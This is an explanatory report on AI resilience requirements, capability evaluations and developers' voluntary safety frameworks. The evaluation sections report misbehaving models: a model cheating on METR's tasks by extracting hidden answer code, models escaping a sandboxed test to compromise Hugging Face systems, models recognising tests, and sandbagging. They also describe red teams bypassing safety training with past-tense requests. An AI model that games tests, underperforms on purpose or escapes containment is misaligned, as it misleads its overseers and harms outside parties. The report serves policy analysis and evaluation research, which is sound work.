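# Mandatory and voluntary AI resilience requirements and their link to capability evaluation

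## What is an AI resilience requirement, and who must meet it?

AI resilience is the ability of organisations and societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm that artificial intelligence causes or enables. A resilience requirement is a duty, or a promise, to reach a stated level of that ability. Some requirements apply to the companies that build AI models, which may have to test a model before release or report accidents afterwards. Others apply to organisations exposed to what the models can do, such as banks, hospitals, power companies and firms that sell synthetic DNA. Governments impose some of these requirements by law, while companies adopt others voluntarily and can usually rewrite them.

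Much of the debate concerns how these duties relate to tests of the models. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these releases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, and add that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

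### What resilience consists of

The four verbs in the definition come from the same review, which sorts protective measures by what they do before, during and after a shock. For a cyberattack, multi-factor authentication and regular searches for weak points help an organisation resist by making a break-in less likely. Network segmentation, which separates parts of a computer system from one another, helps it absorb the shock by letting critical operations continue during the attack. Offline backups help it recover without paying a ransom. Incident reporting and incentives to invest in security help it adapt by making later attacks harder. For a biological attack, the corresponding measures would be screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, contact tracing and quarantine, stockpiles of vaccines, and stronger international rules on biosecurity.

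These measures mostly predate AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well any of them works against AI-enabled harm. A regulator can therefore require a hospital to keep backups without knowing how well they would protect it against an attacker with a capable model.

The parts can also conflict. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), by Gandhi and colleagues, points to a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may mean replacing it. For example, a rule that rewards a bank only for restoring its old software quickly gives it no reason to replace that software.

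*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies measures differently, by where they act in a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Measures aimed at development and spread are "capability-modifying", because they change what models can do or who can reach them. Measures aimed at any later point are adaptation, which includes avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence lowers the chance that the use succeeds once it occurs. Remedy limits the damage once the initial harm has occurred.

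The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors messages to trick particular employees into giving up access. If a model can write such messages in bulk, a company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff, flagging suspicious emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones in advance, as a remedy if a theft happens anyway. A companion essay by one of the paper's authors, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds insurance and compensation for victims.

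Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. By this definition, a developer that trains its model to refuse hacking requests is modifying a capability, not building resilience. The four-part definition is broader, since Bengio and colleagues count outside audits before release as a way to resist, although their glossary drops "resist" and keeps the other three parts. The broader definition is more useful for studying requirements, because one test result can be a reason for both the developer and the people its model might harm to act.

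Bernardi and colleagues argue against relying only on developers to prevent harm, partly because the cost of training a model with a given level of capability falls over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. Developers become harder to oversee as their number grows, and a dangerous capability can spread if even one of them releases a model without protections or has one stolen. Restrictions on models also block students and defenders along with criminals.

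Bernardi and colleagues compare AI policy with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defences. The companion essay uses cars as its comparison. Thanks to seat belts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. Both comparisons are slightly too favourable to AI policy, since societies had most of a century to adapt to cars. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm.

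### Developers, and the people exposed to their models

A few terms recur in nearly every requirement. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or can help a person do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a requirement calls for specified safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep people from misusing a capability or keep it from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who has access, or monitoring use.

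Lawmakers often use a compute threshold instead, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it is only an indirect measure of what the finished model can do.

Developer-side requirements bind the company that builds the model. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets its own thresholds and promises security controls and safeguards at the level it calls "High". At the "Critical" level, it also promises to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, legally requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or in some cases 24.

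Society-side requirements apply to those whom an AI-enabled attack or accident could hurt, or whose products an attacker would need. On 7 July 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises, requiring each bank to submit an action plan against AI-enabled cyber risk by 31 October. *Ireland Update* (2026), by the law firm Maples Group, describes faster repair of software flaws as one of the plan's short-term priorities. The letter added to banks' existing duties under DORA, the EU's financial resilience law. In biology, a rule or pledge that DNA suppliers screen orders and verify customers would also be a society-side requirement. Good screening stops a dangerous order regardless of which AI model, if any, helped the buyer design it.

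Some companies can both expose others to AI failures and help them recover. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that supply customers with AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to complete tasks), often without having trained the underlying model. The more widely such a firm deploys its agents, the more it exposes others to their failures. It can also provide monitoring tools and incident support that help customers recover.

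Simons and colleagues also discuss the objection that talk of resilience treats the technology as inevitable and hands responsibility to people downstream, who must then "adjust". Technology companies have used the word while arguing against regulation. The economics give the objection some force. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, and that each organisation tends to underinvest in resilience because its benefits spread so widely. A hospital that pays to segment its network against AI-assisted attackers is paying for a problem it did not create. The hospital still needs the segmentation, but the objection challenges how the cost is divided and any suggestion that the hospital's spending excuses the developer from its own duties.

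### From a promise to a permit

AI resilience requirements take at least six forms, which differ in what a company must do and in who decides how much protection is enough. The labels "mandatory" and "voluntary" are too coarse to capture these differences.

| Arrangement | What the company owes | Who writes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Its word | The company, alone or with others |
| Published framework | A public document it is free to revise | The company |
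| Law requiring a framework | Publication | The company |
| Law requiring the company to follow its framework | Publication, and conduct that matches | The company |
| State-set baseline | At least a fixed minimum | The state |
| Prior approval | Permission before it trains or releases a model | The state, case by case |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise. The lawyer Jonathan Tam lists it among the voluntary measures that the US administration has favoured in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026). Sixteen developers also promised to publish safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

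The third row of the table is the first to involve law, but developers still write the standard themselves until the fifth row. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, counts three American states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to the AGORA policy database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Having a framework and following it are therefore mandatory, but the developer chooses the level of safety. A developer can comply in full with a lax framework,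 and takes on more legal risk by writing a demanding one.

Australia's government wants to go further. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would impose mandatory protections on frontier AI companies by law and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or thresholds for coverage. Companies would also have to publish safety frameworks, so the law could be a baseline set by the government or something much closer to the American model, depending on how it is drafted.

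The clearest example of prior approval for frontier models is a thought experiment, Stanford Law School's *The AI Resilience Act*. This rough sketch of a hypothetical statute would require developers to hold a development permit, which the state could suspend or revoke if they broke the rules. Bipartisan proposals in Congress would require evaluations before deployment and create ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam reports that none has become law. An evaluation before deployment amounts to prior approval only if someone can refuse permission based on the results.

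A requirement in a later row of the table can be less demanding than one in an earlier row. OpenAI's promise to halt development at "Critical" is more demanding than a statute that only requires the company to describe its methods, but outsiders can enforce only the statute. Society-side duties can also combine external requirements with discretion. The ECB set the deadline and priorities for the banks' action plans but let each bank write its own plan.

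### Measurement, duty, consequence

A capability evaluation protects people only if someone measures what the model can do, at least one legal or voluntary duty depends on the result, and anyone who ignores that duty faces a consequence.

Existing arrangements often lack one of the three. A reporting duty that applies to every model above a compute threshold has legal force, but a worrying test result does not change what it requires. A voluntary framework ties protections quite precisely to measured capability, but a company that breaks it may risk only bad publicity. A fine for failing to publish a framework enforces publication, not the protections the framework describes.

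Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model, unlike its previous one, can break into ordinary corporate networks for a user with no hacking skill. Maples Group reports a similar real case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, even when non-experts used it.

If a developer's framework sets a threshold for hacking ability and its evaluation shows that a model has reached it, the developer is expected to apply the safeguards it promised, which might include restricted access and closer monitoring. If the framework is purely voluntary, nobody outside the company can enforce that promise. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require the large developers it covers to put a framework into practice, make certain public disclosures when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents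 to the state.

A large euro-area bank must give its supervisor a credible plan for fixing flaws faster, and must keep customers' accounts working after an attack. The supervisor presses banks to meet these duties, but others measure what AI models can do. The ECB's letter followed a general warning on 25 June from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The warning described models that could create working attacks in minutes or hours, a job that used to take human experts days or weeks. The letter was not based on a capability threshold in banking rules. Banks then had nearly four months to submit their plans.

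A mid-sized manufacturer with the same vulnerable software may have no duties that mention AI. Like the bank, it can read whatever the developer discloses at release. None of the duties in this example would give either company the test result before release, when it could still repair its systems before attackers exploit them.

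## What can a capability evaluation tell a regulator?

The developer in the last example learned from its own tests that its model could break into corporate networks. Before acting on such a result, a regulator needs to know how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed and how closely the test resembled a real attack. A well-run evaluation can show that a model can do something dangerous under stated conditions, but it is much less reliable for showing that a model cannot. The resulting harm also depends partly on facts outside the model.

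### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators start from a harm scenario, which specifies a kind of attacker, a target and an outcome. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that they also state what the attacker could already do without the model, which obstacle the model removes and which obstacles remain.

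They then choose tasks that stand in for the scenario. To study attacks on company networks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on this network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the attacker's goal as stealing data from a protected internal database.

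Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They give the model instructions, software tools and a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59% on this kind of range when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Outside testers may also lack the access they need. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited use of the model, little information about it and not much time. It proposes three levels of access, from sending queries to a model with minimal background information to examining its internals with comprehensive documentation.

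What a regulator concludes also depends on how the evaluation is scored. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. Counting only finished attacks makes a new ability seem to appear suddenly, while counting steps shows a large improvement in an ability that was already there.

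The evaluators, or the developer, then compare the score with a threshold. Most thresholds are written in words rather than numbers, so this takes judgement. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "High" level for hacking is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". AISI's range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so finishing it does not show that a model meets that part of OpenAI's definition. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which a test on a simulated network cannot measure directly.

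Evaluators test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. They often measure capability with the safeguards switched off, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Red teams, people who play the part of attackers, then try to get past the safeguards on the version that users will receive. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which testers bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They also note that results vary with the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools that the model can use. A red team may therefore miss a weakness because it ran out of time.

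### Why failure is weak evidence

Taking over a simulated network even once shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to the test rather than the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the institute's six longest hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It fell short on the sixth, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

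AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 records of model activity in evaluations from 333 records of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial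 families.

Those scores come from asking models directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

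*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model behaved as its developer intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results looked unreliable. For capability evaluations, the corresponding worry is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, but a low score from a frontier model often has a more ordinary explanation, such as a small token budget.

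Sometimes no test exists for the capability a regulator is concerned about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Even a perfect score on those questions would give a regulator no evidence about these abilities. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that rules based on benchmark scores are subject to the benchmarks' flaws, such as test answers that leak into training data. Purpose-built ranges avoid some of these flaws, but they are scarce, and AISI had two in May 2026.

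A pass also needs checking. It is strong evidence of capability only if someone has looked at how the model succeeded, because a model can reach the right answer in a way the testers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice tests, where shortcuts inflate scores.

### The network range: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10

AISI's two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones come from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model that its developer saves during training. The earlier checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received the later checkpoint. The earlier one was hardly better than GPT-5.5, as some people had argued about Mythos Preview. A regulator therefore needs to know which version a result describes,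 and needs a new result when the developer changes the model.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of room for luck. One standard way to express this is the exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the success rate *p* at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests:

P(3 or more successes in 10 | *p*) = 0.025

The upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of such tests. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the true success rate stays the same.

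| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 49.7–69.7% |

Suppose a duty applies to any model that can finish the range more than half the time. AISI's results don't establish whether either version of Mythos Preview passes that threshold, because both intervals contain 50%. Whether the duty applies would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. It would cover neither version if the regulator must show that a model is above the threshold, and both if the developer must show that its model is below it. More attempts would narrow the intervals, but a model that kept succeeding 60% of the time would need more than 100 attempts before the lower end of its interval rose above 50%.

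The two results alone do not prove that the later version was better at this range. By Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of results, two equally able models would show a gap at least this large 37% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that is stronger evidence of improvement.

Published counts can also disagree. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues give 2 of 10, citing OpenAI's documentation for the model. The difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but it would matter under a rule that counted completions.

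### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

In the second case, the uncertainty comes mainly from deciding what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The test set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

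METR detected more cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

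METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its usual scoring rule makes sense for judging whether a model can do honest software work. A regulator concerned with hacking might read the same attempts differently, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is a relevant skill. CSIS recounts an extreme case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation, compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Any normal scoring rule would count this as a failure to follow the test's instructions, even though the models had hacked a real company.

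METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way for an expert to reach a view, but the conclusion no longer rests on the independent measurement, and part of the evidence comes from the model's developer. OpenAI also had a contractual right to review the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

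### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Neither of those tests included a human user. A common worry about biological weapons is that a model might help a person with little training do work that used to require an expert. Testing this requires people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced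 them.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved, so the trial found no significant benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI help made success less likely.

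The main result supports only limited conclusions. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The participants' work was easier than a real attack in some ways, because they had an equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. But more skilled users might have got more help from the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may be unsuitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but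 it cannot rule out that 2026 models could.

Written tests can give a very different impression. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Both results can be correct, because writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. A regulator who saw only the written test would probably overestimate how much the model helped.

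### How certain should a regulator be before acting?

Regulators cannot wait for certainty, and in some cases they do not need it. Suppose a duty costs a developer $50 million and would fully prevent a harm of $10 billion. The expected benefit is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so the duty pays for itself when

probability × $10 billion > $50 million

which means once the probability exceeds 0.5%. If the duty prevented only a fifth of the harm, the break-even point would rise to 2.5%. The relevant probability is the chance that the harm happens if nobody imposes the duty, which is different from a model's success rate in a test.

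The obvious objection is that so low a threshold would cover every model. No practical evaluation could show that a frontier model's chance of contributing to a disaster is below 0.5%. Even if every test run were a fair sample of real attacks, a model would have to fail about 740 times in a row before the upper end of its exact 95% interval dropped below that figure. Testing would then be pointless, and developers of fairly harmless models would pay $50 million each.

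The best reply is to reserve more expensive duties for models with a higher probability of causing harm. Against the same $10 billion harm, a fully effective duty that cost $1 million would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.01%, while a delay that cost $1 billion would require a probability of 10%. A regulator could apply cheap duties, such as basic monitoring, to every frontier model and use evaluations to decide which models also need the expensive ones. It should then weigh the cost of each additional duty against only the harm that the cheaper duties leave. If basic monitoring halved the probability of the harm, the $50 million duty would be worthwhile only where the original probability was above 1%.

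Anterola and colleagues propose a graded scheme for hacking capability. Its levels run from helping with multi-step operations, through finding software flaws autonomously, to completing intrusions against well-defended targets. A model reaches the lowest level when its rate of finishing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed token budget, a fixed test setup and a number of attempts that the testers declare in advance. To keep one lucky run from qualifying a model, they require the lower end of the exact confidence interval for that rate to be above zero.

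That condition does not achieve the paper's aim, because the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For 1 success in 10 attempts, it is about 0.25%, so one lucky run would be enough to meet the condition. The condition is still a defensible trigger for a light duty, because a single genuine success proves the ability exists. A burdensome duty would need a lower bound well above zero, and more attempts to establish it.

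### Capability and risk

The probability in these calculations depends on more than the model. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm along each route to an attack as

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

and then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on small firms, succeed 2% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage with each success. The annual harm is $40 million. If a new model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $120 million, so the model has added $80 million. If the developer keeps the model away from criminals, or if the firms repair their systems so thoroughly that the extra attempts all fail, it adds nothing. Its score on AISI's range is the same in every case.

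The range measures something close to the middle term, but only against weak targets. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company systems once given access to the network. AISI could not determine whether well-defended systems were at risk, and it plans to add active defences to future ranges. The vulnerability of real companies needs to be measured separately.

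Exposure depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues assign public access a value of 1, restricted access a lower value, and downloadable models possibly a higher one, because users can remove their safeguards. Under their central assumptions, a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if restrictions cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose $1 billion because it appears in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk, although California's figure applies to a single incident, not a yearly total.

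The 1.5% figure depends heavily on uncertain inputs. It scales with an estimate of annual global cybercrime losses of $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. Their list of missing evidence is more useful to a regulator. To judge whether restricted access works, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks approve the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse, and how well the developer protects accounts and the model from theft.

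How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the resources the attacker already has, which CSIS compares to a partly built ladder to which AI adds rungs. In August 2026, researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. This required expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A well-equipped laboratory could add such a model to what it already has, but a novice would still lack most of the other resources needed.

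Some developers therefore judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This is the right comparison for deciding what one release changes, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk, because a developer that always compares its new model with the latest rival may find only a small step each time. A regulator would also need a fixed baseline, such as what the same attacker could do without AI.

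## What have AI companies promised voluntarily, and have they kept their promises?

AI companies still mostly decide for themselves what to do after a dangerous test result. The leading developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks, where they name the capabilities that worry them and the protections they will apply once a model has those capabilities. Their record since 2023 is mixed. In 2026, OpenAI delayed training, restricted one model and held back another after alarming test results and accidents. That year, Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

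### How a framework turns a result into an action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability closely. Tests must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what older tools made possible, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The dollar figure is over a hundred times the $1 billion in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk, so a disaster could count under those laws but not under the framework. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through other safety measures.

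Three fields meet the conditions: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. For each, OpenAI describes a "High" and a "Critical" threshold and tests its models against them. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table below lists Anthropic's own plans next to OpenAI's thresholds for hacking.

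| Finding about the model | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High": it automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, "Critical": it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
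| Anthropic: it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic: it can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Anthropic: it has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and Anthropic's monitoring |
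| Anthropic: it fully automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log critical development work, test the model's alignment and publish an externally reviewed report |

Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking leaves room for interpretation, as OpenAI's do. Anthropic's table has no separate row for hacking, so a model would not cross one of Anthropic's thresholds just by taking over AISI's simulated corporate network, although the same result would be important evidence under OpenAI's framework.

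The companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of the automation. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power and more efficient methods together multiply the effective scale of training by 9. Two years of such progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. One of OpenAI's tests for "Critical" self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. With Anthropic's baseline, a full year at five times the speed would multiply the effective scale by 9⁵, or 59,049. If AI research ran at three times its former speed, Anthropic's condition could be met while OpenAI's was not. OpenAI also has an earlier indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but the company would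 have to decide what counts as one.

Vague wording gives a company room to reach the conclusion it prefers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that a model could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it can automate work, which is what the "High" threshold for hacking requires. It also argues that the framework leaves it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic concedes a similar problem in its own policy, which now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of controls. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

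### Where the promises came from

METR first proposed responsible scaling policies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it presented as another way to meet the July commitments. Under the Seoul promise of May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish such policies, which some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already done.

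The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, like the 2023 commitments, relies on the companies that signed it to keep their promises.

### What companies report about their own compliance

Much of the public evidence on whether companies keep these promises comes from the companies themselves. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its progress on the commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The company pointed to its framework and said it remained committed to fulfilling these promises. Such an account is good evidence that a framework exists, but weak evidence that the company follows it when doing so is expensive.

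Anthropic has been more specific, and its page of policy updates includes an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests specified in the policy without updating the policy, though the text was ambiguous and may have required an update. Some evaluations did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason in steps. The policy also specified that tests should show that a model was still a factor of six in scale away from danger, but in one field Anthropic had not designed its tests to show this.

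Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the late evaluations. The missing elicitation techniques are more serious, because a model that fails a poorly run test may still have the ability being tested. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially understated what its models could do, but it was assessing its own work.

Anthropic then relaxed several of the requirements. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed testing, and it replaced the factor of six with a more general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect results. Both changes are defensible, but they mean that anyone checking Anthropic's later conduct against its later policy would find fewer lapses, even if the conduct had stayed the same.

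Anthropic has plainly kept some of its promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. By April it had also launched a set of ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention, meeting two goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Anthropic describes such goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and not as hard commitments, so meeting them is little evidence of what it would do if a promise conflicted with releasing a valuable product.

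Under the current policy, Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer will check, for example, whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time, but not whether the risks were acceptable. Outside experts must review the substance of a report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information essential to judging the risk. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold, though a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

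### When results and accidents slowed OpenAI down

OpenAI had a much harder promise to keep in 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

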